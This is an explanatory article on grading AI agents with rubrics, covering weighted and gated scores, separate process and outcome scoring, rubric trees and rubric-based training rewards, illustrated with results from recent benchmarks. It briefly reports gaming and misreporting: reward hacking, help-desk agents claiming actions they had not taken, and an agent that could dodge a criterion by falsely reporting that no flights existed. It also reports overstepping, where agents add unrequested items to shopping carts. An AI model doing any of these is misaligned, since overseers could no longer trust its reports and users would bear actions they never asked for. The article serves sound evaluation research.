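# Grading AI agents with rubrics: task decomposition, tool use, verification, recovery and usefulness

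## Agents, trajectories and rubrics

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a database query, and reading what they return before the next step. Developers build agents to repair software, model company finances, draft legal documents and handle customer requests. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging such work, and the grader is the person, program or other AI model that applies it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement, where they turn a teacher's unspoken sense of quality into written standards that a second marker can apply.

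Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) worked with 502 current and former bankers to build *BankerToolBench*, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a common way of scoring them). In one investment banking task, the agent plays a junior analyst who must model a merger between Raytheon and General Dynamics. The agent can look up share prices and regulatory filings, run code and edit files. At the end it submits an Excel workbook, which is the deliverable. In other kinds of work, the deliverable might be a code change or a sent message.

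The trajectory is the full record of the run: the messages, actions, tool calls, tool outputs and any screenshots. It can be very long. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected 24 banking runs that averaged about 25 tool calls each. On one task, sending the whole record to a model took about 357,000 tokens (word fragments) per request. The record includes the agent's closing message, which is weak evidence of what happened. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

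### Why pass or fail is too coarse

The simplest way to grade an agent is to pass or fail its final result. Suppose two agents each have to produce a spreadsheet of a company's quarterly revenue. One opens the four filings, copies the figures and checks their sum against the annual report. The other cannot open the third filing, so it guesses that quarter's revenue from the previous two and happens to be right. The spreadsheets are identical, so both agents pass. Anyone who needs the same spreadsheet next year should still prefer the first agent, but they can't identify it from the grades alone.

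*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 coding runs that had passed their tests, produced by eight models ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6. It labelled each step as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping, and compared the sequence with other successful runs on the same task. It scored 10.7% of the passes as "Lucky", meaning that the agent had retried blindly, repeatedly broken and repaired its code, skipped its checks, or worked in a jumbled order. Only 20.2% were clean throughout. The lucky share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. These percentages depend on where the researchers put their cutoff, and an unusual but sensible route may score badly because few other runs took it. The 10.7% figure is therefore not a precise measure of luck, but the spread between models is hard to dismiss.

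*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports worse results for customer service. It re-examines runs on τ-bench, a simulated airline and retail help desk, with GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 as the agents. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes contained a violation, such as a misstated refund policy or a claim to have done something the agent had not done. These figures count broken rules, while Sahoo and colleagues looked for clumsy work, so the two sets do not measure the same thing. GPT-5 was also the main grader, so the figures include some grading errors.

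A fail grade hides as much about a run as a pass does. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) notes, when describing how to select runs for training, that an attempt blocked late by its environment can still contain useful finished subtasks. Anthropic similarly argues for partial credit, saying that a support agent that diagnoses the problem and confirms the customer's identity but fails to issue the refund has done meaningfully better than one that fails immediately.

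### Criteria and the weighted score

A rubric divides one overall verdict into many smaller ones. Chen and colleagues distinguish holistic grading, which gives one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and from atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Rubrics for agents tend to be atomic, with one-line criteria that the grader marks as met or unmet.

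The merger task has 167 such lines. When an agent running GPT-5.4 attempted it, the grader (a model that could open the files and run code) marked the balance-sheet criterion unmet because assets exceeded liabilities plus equity by $1,802 million. The agent had left out minority interest. Another criterion required total sources and uses of funds to fall within $6,130 million of $122,625.8 million. The workbook had $119,332.1 million, so the grader marked that one met. A third required every calculated value to be a live formula, but the grader found a typed number, 6592, in cell B16 of the income statement. Bankers care about this because a typed number doesn't update when somebody changes an assumption upstream.

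To turn the verdicts into a score, the evaluator gives each criterion a weight, adds up the weights of the criteria that were met, and divides by the total of all the weights. With *w* for a criterion's weight, and *p* equal to 1 if the criterion is met and 0 if it is not:

score = (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

For the revenue spreadsheet, a small rubric might give weight 5 to correct figures, 3 to taking every figure from a filing, and 2 to the requested layout. The agent that guessed meets the first and third criteria but not the second, so it scores (5 + 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7. The agent that read all four filings scores 1.0. Unlike the pass mark, the rubric distinguishes the two agents, but only because it includes the second criterion.

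The weights are a judgment about importance, and on a short rubric they can change the score considerably. If the evaluator swaps the 5 and the 3, the guessing agent's score drops to 0.5. Weights matter less on long rubrics. Lau and colleagues use weights of 1, 3, 5 and 10, from "nice to have" to "critical", over an average of 150 criteria per task. When they rescored their nine models with equal weights, GPT-5.4 stayed first and no model moved by more than one place.

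A weighted average also lets success on minor criteria make up for failure on a vital one. GPT-5.4 met somewhat more than half of the banking criteria overall, yet it met every critical criterion on only 2% of the tasks. To prevent this, an evaluator can make a criterion a gate, so that missing it fails the whole run. The strictest version treats every criterion as a gate. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports results on that basis for CoreCraft, a set of agent tasks with expert-written rubrics, where the strongest public model met all the criteria on 30.8% of tasks.

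### Executable checks and natural-language criteria

A program can check some criteria. A unit test runs code and compares the result with the expected one, and SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, grades repairs this way. On a simulated help desk, a script can compare the final database with the one a correct run would produce. Anthropic describes such executable checks as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. On CORE-Bench, a test for research agents, one check rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. Claude Opus 4.5's score on that benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic addressed such grading faults, ambiguous tasks and an overly restrictive setup for the agent.

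A natural-language criterion is a sentence that the grader has to interpret, such as "the recommendation follows from the analysis". Such a criterion can still test something objective. Dücker and colleagues sorted 2,464 natural-language banking criteria by the main kind of check each one required. Recomputing a figure from its inputs accounted for 21.2%, and confirming a number against the brief or the source data for another 16.2%. Required disclosures and the soundness of qualitative claims came to only 5.2%. Much of this is arithmetic, but the criteria are written in English because nobody knows beforehand which file, tab or cell the agent will use, so the grader has to find the number first. In one of the banking tasks, the criterion about live formulas was an English sentence, and the model grading it wrote or ran a script that counted the formulas in the workbook and found none.

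The limits of fixed answers showed most clearly in law. Early legal benchmarks mostly compared a model's output with predefined targets, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), and evaluators moved to expert assessment as they took up open-ended work products. Nagl (2026) explains in *SoK*, a survey of legal grading, that no answer key can list every acceptable text when a candidate writes free prose applying law to facts. German examination law also forbids examiners to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. Yet experts who grade by overall impression are not very reliable. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, and the reliability of a single professor's grade was only .58 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

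Nagl finds that since 2025, legal benchmarks have converged on using a rubric that an expert writes for each task and a model applies. The legal AI company Harvey released a large benchmark of this kind in May 2026. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) reports that it has more than 1,200 tasks and more than 75,000 expert-written criteria, or roughly sixty per task. Vals AI, which runs the benchmark on a held-out set of tasks, gives the agent tools to read, write, edit and search files and to run commands.

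Evaluators in finance and research both turned to rubrics, for somewhat different reasons. Lau and colleagues observe that a financial model or slide deck can fall short in countless ways, many of which affect whether a banker would use it. For research, Anthropic points out that "comprehensive" means one thing for a market scan and another for a scientific report, that experts disagree about it, and that the underlying sources keep changing. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) uses two benchmarks that address this with highly detailed rubrics. ResearchRubrics has 2,593 criteria for 101 prompts, and DeepResearchBench II has 9,430 for 132 tasks, which took more than 400 hours of expert review.

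Rubrics can be shorter than that. *MyPCBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a personal computer, averages 6.5 criteria per task, and its grader checks each criterion separately against the complete action history and every screenshot. A rubric of any length introduces a source of error that executable checks don't have, because the grader can misread either the criterion or the agent's work.

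### Five qualities of an agent's work

Whether anyone can rely on an agent depends largely on five qualities. Task decomposition is how well the agent divides a request into subtasks and puts them in a workable order. Tool use is whether it picks suitable tools, calls them with the right inputs and uses their output properly. Verification means checking its own work, as the careful agent did when it compared its quarterly figures with the annual total. Recovery means noticing an error during the run, finding its cause and repairing its effects. Usefulness is whether the person who asked for the work can use the deliverable as intended without redoing it.

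A grader can judge usefulness largely from the deliverable. Task decomposition, tool use, verification and recovery show up mainly in the trajectory, so grading them requires a process score for how well the agent worked, in addition to the outcome score for whether it achieved the user's goal.

### Measuring an agent and training one

An evaluator can apply a rubric to a finished agent to compare it with others or find where it fails. A developer can also use the same rubric to train an agent through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks many times, and each attempt receives a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

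*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the weighted score above as the reward. The researchers note that a single executable check is a special case of this score, a rubric with one line. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and the algorithm updated the model. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on a plain 1-to-10 rating. In that version, the grader saw all the criteria and gave one overall rating instead of using the formula. This worked better than adding up fixed weights, which the researchers found could be brittle.

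Those were written answers with no tools involved. For agents, the reward can also go to individual steps. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) trained a compact model by scoring each turn on criteria such as whether the tool call was accurate and how much the agent learned from it. During training, the rate of faulty actions fell by about 20%, and the overall score on the validation tasks rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0.

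A rubric must meet a higher standard for training than for measurement. A badly worded criterion gives some runs the wrong score, and if developers train on it, they also repeatedly reward the model for whatever satisfies the wording. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stagnates or falls.

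## Scoring the work and the result separately

An agent can fail a task without doing anything wrong, for example because a website requires a password the user never supplied or the item it was asked to buy has sold out. A single score for the run is then misleading either way. Scoring only the result gives this agent the same zero as one that never looked for the item, while giving credit for sensible steps can produce a high score for a run that left the user with nothing.

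An agent can also work badly and still get the right answer. *ClawTrack* (2026), which scores runs turn by turn, describes an agent that spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before it stumbled on the answer. That run had a perfect task score and a process score of 0.38. Another agent used its information well in the early turns, but it handed over an output it had not checked and scored zero on the task. Process quality and task success had a correlation of 0.466 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so they are clearly related, but neither is a good substitute for the other.

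In regulated work, a correct result may not be enough, because an agent can reach it without following the rules. In one kind of task in *CXBench* (2026), a customer service benchmark, the agent has to file a banking dispute. The outcome check tests whether a dispute exists for the right transaction with the right details. A separate process grader checks whether the agent gave the customer the required disclosures and followed the required order.

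### Two questions about one run

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents the Universal Verifier, a grader that scores the work and the result separately. Computer use agents operate websites and applications by clicking and typing, as a person would. The grader writes a rubric from the user's request before it receives the run, then scores the run using the action history and screenshots.

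The process score is the ordinary weighted score with two changes: a criterion can earn part of its points, and the grader drops any criterion whose conditions did not arise. Over the criteria that remain:

process score = points earned / points available

Where the researchers need a pass or fail, they count 0.8 or more as a process success.

The outcome score is a yes or no answer to the question "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" The grader judges the end state from the user's position, regardless of whose fault a failure was. This requires a view of what users care about. Rosset and colleagues assume that users care about their main purpose and forgive small errors, such as a price of $5.95 reported as $6, but don't forgive an invented fact or a warranty they didn't ask for. If a user asks for a table through Resy and the agent books it through OpenTable, the researchers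 would usually count the task as done, though they accept that users differ on this.

### Failures the agent can and cannot control

The process score deducts points only for failures that the agent could have avoided. Rosset and colleagues treat these as outside its control:

- CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) and login walls, when the agent has no credentials
- discontinued products and closed businesses
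- sold-out items and fully booked dates
- searches where nothing on the site meets all the user's conditions

An agent loses points for failures that count as controllable, including choosing the wrong product, reasoning badly, making things up, ignoring an available filter and giving up after one failed attempt.

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a steel kettle costing less than $50 in their cart at a particular shop. The agent searches, finds a suitable kettle and clicks the button to add it. The shop demands a login, the agent has no password, and it tells the user so. Now change one fact. The agent's first search comes back empty because its query was too narrow, and it gives up and reports that the shop has no such kettle. An invented ten-point rubric might score the two runs like this:

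| Criterion | Points available | Stopped by login wall | Gives up after one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the shop properly | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Identifies a steel kettle under $50 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Adds it to the cart | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Process score** | | **10/10 = 1.0** | **1/10 = 0.1** |
| **Outcome** | | **Failure** | **Failure** |

The grader gives full marks for adding the kettle, even though the cart is empty, because the agent had done everything it could. Both runs rightly get the same outcome score, since neither user has a kettle in the cart. Whoever has to fix the problem can use the process scores to tell whether the user needs to supply a password, as in the first run, or the agent needs to be improved, as in the second.

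A login wall is easy to classify, but an empty search page is harder because it could mean that the shop has no such kettle or that the agent searched badly. The grader has to work out which from the screenshots. Under the researchers' guidance, if an agent reports that a business has no online booking, and none of the relevant pages shows any, the grader accepts the claim. If an agent names the top hockey team in the Western Conference after checking only one of its two divisions, the grader marks an omission.

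Agents also have to know when to stop. An agent that pauses before a payment succeeds on both scores if the user has not authorised the payment, but fails both if the user gave permission in advance. For a blocked run, the grader gives full process credit only if the agent reported the obstacle clearly and did not try an alternative. If it did try another source and delivered a correct result, the outcome is also a success. This leaves a gap, because an agent that tries a second source and fails there too has arguably worked harder than one that stopped at the first obstacle, yet it isn't guaranteed full credit.

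### Criteria that apply only sometimes

Some requests include a fallback. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi on certain dates, or to be told if there are no such flights. The grader writes the rubric without knowing which answer will be right, so they make the seat-price criterion conditional on the flights existing and decide afterwards whether to count it.

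The rubric gave 2 points for running the search, 7 for establishing whether direct flights existed in both directions, and 4 for reporting the seat price. The flights existed, and the agent lost only 3 of the price points, so it scored 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no flights, the grader would have removed the price criterion from both the points earned and the points possible, and an agent that correctly reported that there were none would have scored 9/9. If the criterion had stayed in, the same complete and correct answer would have scored 9/13, or 0.69, and missed the 0.8 threshold.

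The grader decides from the screenshots whether the condition was met. If it relied on the agent's report, an agent could avoid a difficult criterion by falsely claiming that there were no flights.

### Actions that nobody requested

A rubric written from the request can't list everything an agent might do wrong. In another of the researchers' examples, a user asked an agent to compare Amazon's and AutoZone's shipping options for a coolant sensor. The agent put the sensor in the shopping cart. No criterion mentioned the cart, because the task didn't involve buying anything.

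After scoring the run against the rubric, the grader checks it again for unrequested actions with material effects, such as adding an extra item to a cart or enrolling in a service. It adds a criterion for any that the rubric has not already penalised. In a Microsoft Research post of the same title, Rosset and colleagues show the finished rubric for the sensor run. The agent scored 12 out of 20, including 0 out of 2 for the item in the cart. Without that added criterion it would have scored 12 out of 18, so the side effect lowered its process score from 0.67 to 0.60.

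The deduction depends on how serious the side effect is, and here it was small. In the outcome score, by contrast, an unrequested side effect almost always means failure. Suppose the kettle agent had got past the login and added the right kettle, along with an unrequested bottle of descaler. With a similar two-point penalty, its process score would be 10/12, or 0.83, which is still a success. An evaluator who looked only at process scores would miss the descaler. For agents that spend real money, it would make sense to treat the side-effect criterion as a gate.

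Such actions were rare in the runs that Rosset and colleagues examined. The highest rate was about two per hundred runs, for GPT-5 on WebTailBench, a set of 609 everyday web tasks such as booking hotels and comparing prices.

### How far the two scores diverge

The researchers scored runs by two agents on three web benchmarks. One agent used GPT-5, and the other was Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model built for computer use. In the table, process success means a process score of at least 0.8.

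| Benchmark | Agent | Process success | Outcome success | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 49.0% | 37.9% | 11.1 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 79.4% | 71.0% | 8.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 25.8% | 15.8% | 10.0 |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 64.9% | 48.6% | 16.3 |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% | 16.4 |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 63.5% | 39.9% | 23.6 |

GPT-5 has the largest gap between process and outcome success on WebTailBench. At least 23.6% of its runs must have passed on process and failed on outcome, which is more than a third of its process successes. These failures can't all be blamed on the websites, because an agent can lose a fifth of the points through its own mistakes and still meet the 0.8 threshold for process. One of those mistakes can be enough to make the outcome fail.

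Some of the gap may also come from the tasks. According to the release notes for Microsoft's *Fara-7B*, many of the original WebTailBench tasks had dates that expired in November 2025, and Microsoft replaced them in May 2026. An agent can't book a room for a night that has passed, so after the dates expired, a careful agent could get full process credit for such a task and still fail on outcome.

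WebTailBench's original grader, which gives a single verdict, put GPT-5's success rate at 62.5%. That is almost the same as the process figure and far above the 39.9% of runs in which the user got what they wanted. The match with the process figure is partly a coincidence, because the two graders often disagreed about which runs had succeeded. Microsoft now lets people report outcome, process or both, with outcome as the default. It says in its notes to expect "slightly higher numbers" from process, but for GPT-5 the process figure was much higher.

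Splitting the scores can also change which model looks best. Sahoo and colleagues ranked eight models by how often their code passed the tests, and again by the quality of the work in the passing runs. Claude Opus 4.6 came third on passes and sixth on quality. GPT-4o came last on passes and third on quality, but it passed only 34.9% of its runs, so its quality score covers fewer successes and is not enough reason to choose it as a coding agent.

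### Choosing runs to train on

Developers often train models to imitate recorded runs, so they have to decide which runs are worth copying. The *NorthCUA Technical Report*, published in November 2026 with a family of computer use models, describes a rubric that assesses task fulfilment and execution separately. For fulfilment, the grader turns the request into specific questions and answers each one. If the user asked for a particular procedure, following it counts as part of fulfilment. For execution, the grader reports on the quality of the process, efficiency, safety and side effects, and the causes of any failure. It also records how uncertain its judgments are, so that unresolved cases can be checked further.

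The grader is also an agent, and it can inspect the workspace before the system shuts the workspace down. If the task was to export a PDF, the run's record can show that the agent gave the export command. The grader can then check whether the PDF exists and open it to see whether the contents are right. Each finding in the grader's report points to the evidence behind it.

Separate scores let developers choose runs according to what they want to teach. They can set a strict standard for efficiency when collecting concise demonstrations, and keep successful runs in which the agent made a mistake and corrected it when teaching recovery. A single combined score would tend to rank those recovery runs below runs without mistakes, so selecting the highest-scoring runs would tend to remove the examples of recovery.

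NorthCUA's first training stage used more than 100,000 runs that the grader had judged complete and worth learning from. The second used about 3,000 long runs, each of which had to pass an executable check on the result before the developers considered how well the agent had worked. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the reward came from executable checks on the finished workspace, so process judgments helped choose the examples for imitation but did not set the reward.

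Rosset and colleagues compared selecting training runs by process with selecting them by outcome. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 3,000 runs chosen each way and tested it on Online-Mind2Web. It succeeded on 28% of tasks after process selection and 24% after outcome selection, compared with 20% when an older grader chose the runs. With 9,000 runs, the process and outcome versions tied at 29%. The researchers were somewhat surprised that process selection did so well, and suspect that the 0.8 threshold helped by admitting runs with some imperfections. Online-Mind2Web has about 300 tasks, so the four-point lead is only about 12 tasks. This is weak evidence for preferring process selection, but it suggests that discarding every run with a failed outcome can waste good demonstrations.

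### Objections to process scores

Process scores can penalize an agent for using a better approach than the one the rubric's writer had in mind. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. It considers grading what the agent produced often better than grading the path it took. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex coding tasks.

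Of the 122 coding runs that Sahoo and colleagues labelled "Lucky", 15 had taken a valid alternative approach and lost marks because they differed from the other successful runs. The rubrics of Rosset and colleagues are less likely to penalise valid alternatives, because most of their criteria describe intermediate goals and leave the agent to decide how to reach them.

Process graders can also count many violations that hardly matter. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 help-desk runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect outcome scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them. In 128 of a larger set of 140 runs, the agent broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Most customers would never notice that, but they might notice a wrong calculation, which an agent risks when it skips a required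 tool. The same grader flags both violations, and a bare count gives them equal weight.

The path deserves a score only if someone could reasonably object to it even after a good result. A bank's customer is entitled to the disclosures even if the dispute goes through, but has no reason to object to the order of the agent's searches. This test is harder to apply to a τ²-bench task that Anthropic describes, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and used it to book a flight. The benchmark recorded a failure. Anthropic thought the customer had got a better solution, though the airline might have disagreed.

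Another objection is that process scores reward effort even when the user gets nothing from it. A process score of 1.0 doesn't help the person who wanted a kettle and didn't get one. Rosset and colleagues accept this, and say that a score mixing process with outcome will be too lenient on some runs and too harsh on others. They also found that human annotators agreed less about process than about outcome, which is another reason not to rely on the process score alone.

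Their answer is to report both. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) goes further, reporting whether the agent reached the goal, whether it respected the constraints on how to work, and whether it gathered enough evidence for its result. Where all three apply, it sorts runs into four groups: full success, goal reached with a process violation, goal reached within the constraints but on insufficient evidence, and goal not reached. It scores process in only 19 of its 24 task families, because the other five ask for an answer and don't constrain how the agent finds it. Not scoring process there avoids some of the unfairness that Anthropic warns about.

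Reporting the two scores side by side stops a high process score from hiding a failed outcome. It does not correct an inaccurate process score. The 15 unusual coding runs would still have unfair process scores, but readers would see that the runs passed. The two judgments also need to stay reasonably independent. When Rosset and colleagues let an AI agent revise their grader, its most effective change was to show the process score to the part of the grader that judges the outcome. If the process score was 95% or higher, that part had to name a specific critical problem before it could fail the run. The change improved agreement with human annotators, but it also made a high process score count towards judging the outcome successful.

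## Scoring task decomposition and tool use

A process score needs criteria for each part of the agent's work, starting with how it divides the request into subtasks. The grader can judge that division from the agent's plan or from the subgoals it reaches, but an agent with a good plan may still reach none of them. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 long web tasks, and GPT-5.4 scored zero on seven. On four of those seven, it wrote a long, detailed plan that correctly identified which pages to visit and what to collect, then stopped after a few steps, sometimes without using the browser. A grader that read only the plan would have given these runs high marks.

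### Grading the plan

Plans are still worth grading, because a bad plan can explain why everything after it failed. *RubricEM* (2026), a method for training research agents, divides the trajectory into planning, research, review and answering, each with its own criteria. The grader scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2 and must cite evidence from the trajectory. Some criteria describe flaws, and a 2 on those means the agent fully showed the flaw. The planning stage can be graded only if the agent writes its plan in a marked block at the start, so an agent that plans as it goes would leave the grader nothing to score there.

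Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, published a four-level scale for "problem understanding and decomposition" in January 2026:

- **Excellent:** the agent fully understands the task and consistently pursues well-defined subgoals.
- **Good:** it mostly understands the task, with slight misalignment or some unnecessary subgoals.
- **Needs improvement:** it misunderstands part of the instructions, so it drifts from the goal or leaves part of the task undone.
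- **Poor:** it misinterprets the task so badly that the output is irrelevant.

The scale is mostly about understanding, so an agent that understands the request perfectly but tackles the subtasks in an unworkable order doesn't clearly belong at any level. The difference between "good" and "needs improvement" also depends on what the grader considers minor. Wan and colleagues based their scales on 555 errors that annotators found in failed research runs. They tested whether their grader could catch wrong answers, but not whether it put an agent's decomposition at the right level, so there is little evidence that two graders would agree on the level.

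A narrower criterion is easier to apply. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) studies agents that can delegate parts of a search to other agents. Its grader fails a subtask, even if the answer is correct, when the agent keeps passing on nearly the whole goal, reworded or not, without meaningfully dividing it. The grader can check this by comparing the task the agent received with the ones it delegated.

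### Checkpoints and partial credit

Graders can instead ignore the plan and grade the subgoals. A checkpoint is a subgoal that the grader can confirm, such as creating a file or finding a figure. Each checkpoint earns partial credit, and agents can divide the work however they like as long as they reach the same checkpoints.

A long list of checkpoints can distort the score, because the parts of a task that are easiest to itemise get the most checkpoints. A rubric tree corrects for this. The evaluator divides the task into branches, divides those further, and has the grader judge only the smallest items, the leaves. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the items directly beneath it, and these averages combine up the tree into a single score for the task. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) uses rubric trees to grade agents' attempts to replicate machine-learning papers.

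Suppose a rubric tree has two branches: collecting sales data, with weight 1 and six leaf criteria, and forecasting next year's sales, with weight 2 and two leaf criteria. An agent meets all the data criteria but only one of the forecasting criteria. On a flat list with equal weights, it scores 7/8, or 0.88. On the tree, it scores 1.0 for collection and 0.5 for forecasting, so the total is (1 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.5) / 3, or 0.67. The half-finished forecast lowers the tree score more because forecasting makes up two thirds of it, while the six easy data criteria make up three quarters of the flat score.

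Partial credit also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the work. One *Odysseys* task is to plan a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, and one criterion requires an itinerary with a game at every stadium. An agent that found games for 20 stadiums would get the same zero on that criterion as an agent that found none. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored zero on every task of this breadth. They often got stuck in the first phase, such as collecting schedules, and never reached the flights, hotels or final document. That is a real failure of decomposition, but a developer can't tell from a zero how far the agent got.

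### Average scores and all-met scores

Jang and colleagues built their tasks largely from the browsing histories of volunteers. Each task has 3 to 12 criteria (6.1 on average), and each criterion comes with instructions for deciding whether the agent met it. The grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judges the criteria one at a time from the agent's actions and screenshots. The researchers report the average share of criteria met and the share of tasks on which the agent met all of them.

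The two figures can rank agents differently. Here are invented results for two agents on four tasks with five criteria each:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | All met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 80% | 0% |
| Agent B | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 60% | 50% |

Agent A is better for someone who plans to finish the work by hand, since it always gets most of the way, while Agent B is better for someone who needs finished work and can easily tell when a run has failed. Similarly, in the real results, Qwen-3.5-4B scored slightly higher than Qwen-3.5-9B on average (42.9% to 42.6%), but the larger model completed more tasks perfectly (13.5% to 10.7%).

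Among the models tested in April 2026, Opus 4.6 scored highest on both measures. It averaged 68.9% and met every criterion on 44.5% of tasks, while GPT-5.4 averaged 55.4% and met every criterion on 33.5%. The difference between the measures was much larger on the hardest 109 tasks, where Opus averaged 53.2% but met every criterion on only 11.0%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are more useful for comparing the two measures than for judging what agents can do now.

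All-met scores also tend to fall as rubrics get longer. If an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it will meet all of them 73% of the time on a rubric of three criteria, 53% on one of six and 28% on one of twelve. In *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's all-met score fell from 26.3% on rubrics of up to five criteria to 6.5% on rubrics of ten or more, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell only from 48.4% to 40.7%. The tasks with long rubrics may also have been harder. Even so, an evaluator who splits one criterion into three can lower an agent's all-met score without any change in the agent's work.

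### From subtasks to a finished project

An agent that does well on every subtask may still not produce a usable whole. In November 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *DeliverBench* with 150 subtasks across 11 professional projects, including financial due diligence, an audit and drug safety reporting. New documents and client feedback arrive along the way, and the agent has to build on its own earlier files, so a mistake it doesn't fix can spread to later work.

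The grader scores what the agent submits after each subtask. At the end, it scores the complete package by checking how good the individual files are, whether they are consistent with one another, and whether the client could accept the package as a whole. Liu and colleagues call the average subtask score a process score, but it measures intermediate deliverables and gives little information about how the agent produced them.

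All seven systems scored 11.3 to 18.5 points out of 100 lower on the final package than on the subtasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 79.8 on the subtasks and 65.0 on the final package, which was the best final score. On the interior design project, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 80.8 on the subtasks and scored 45.7 on the final package.

In a financial project, one failure began when the client corrected a planned payment from 4,841.5 to 4,249.2 (in units of 10,000 yuan). GLM 5.2 recorded the correction in a note but left the old number in the schedule used for the calculations. It would still have met a criterion that checked only whether the agent had recorded the feedback. Similar failures were common in the audit project. All seven systems addressed the reviewer's comments directly, but only four met the criterion for carrying the changes through to the related files, and only one met the criterion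 for making them traceable across files.

The individual files were often the weakest part of the agents' work. Averaged by system, file quality ranged from 38.1 to 65.7, compared with 50.9 to 73.0 for consistency across files and 56.1 to 74.3 for acceptance of the package. These scores don't quite support the conclusion that agents do the parts well but fail to fit them together. The file-quality scores reuse 1,150 of the 3,828 subtask criteria, and those may be harder than the rest, which could explain some of the drop. Some could also come from files that were good when the agent submitted them but went out of date as the project moved on.

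The results also show that systems with similar scores can use very different amounts of time and tokens. Opus 5, running in Claude Code, took an average of 10.51 hours and 124.1 million tokens per project, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, took 2.05 hours and 36.4 million tokens. Opus passed 75 subtasks at a 90-point threshold and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 54, but Opus's final packages scored only 1.3 points higher. With 11 projects and one run per project, that lead is too small to establish which system delivers better packages.

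### When a prescribed order is fair

Some rubrics also grade whether the agent followed a particular workflow. Li and colleagues built 842 tasks from skills, which are sets of written instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of job. To draft the criteria, they had an agent attempt each task with and without the skill and compared the two runs. Two experts then revised the draft. One category of criteria, workflow adherence, covers whether the agent "visibly follows" the skill's named phases in the prescribed order.

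Most agents followed most of the workflow. The average share of workflow criteria met ranged from 80.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 96.3% for GLM-5.2. The share of tasks on which the agent met all of them varied much more, from 43.3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 86.2% for GLM-5.2. When the criteria for checking work and staying within scope were included, GLM-5.2 met every process criterion on only 28.7% of tasks, so it missed those criteria on more tasks than the workflow criteria. The all-met figures also depend on which model does the grading. On one sample of 50 tasks, Opus 4.8 met every process criterion on 26% and 20% of tasks in two rounds of grading by GPT-5.5, but on 8% when Sonnet 5.5 graded the same runs.

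The researchers scored process only in runs where the agent had the skill. This is necessary for fairness, since an agent can't follow an order that nobody gave it, but it isn't sufficient. In one task, the agent analyses how concentrated the world's nickel supply is, and a criterion requires it to extract, compute, write and validate in that order. The agent has to extract the production figures before it can compute anything from them. But an agent that validated each file as soon as it had written it would break the order and might well catch mistakes earlier.

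A rubric can fairly require steps to be done in a particular order when a later step depends on an earlier one, or when doing them out of order could cause harm. For example, an agent should convert amounts to the same currency before adding them, back up a database before changing it, and confirm a caller's identity before reading out a bank balance. A rubric can also require an order that the client asked for, such as one needed to keep an audit trail. Otherwise, it should score the subgoals and let the agent choose the order.

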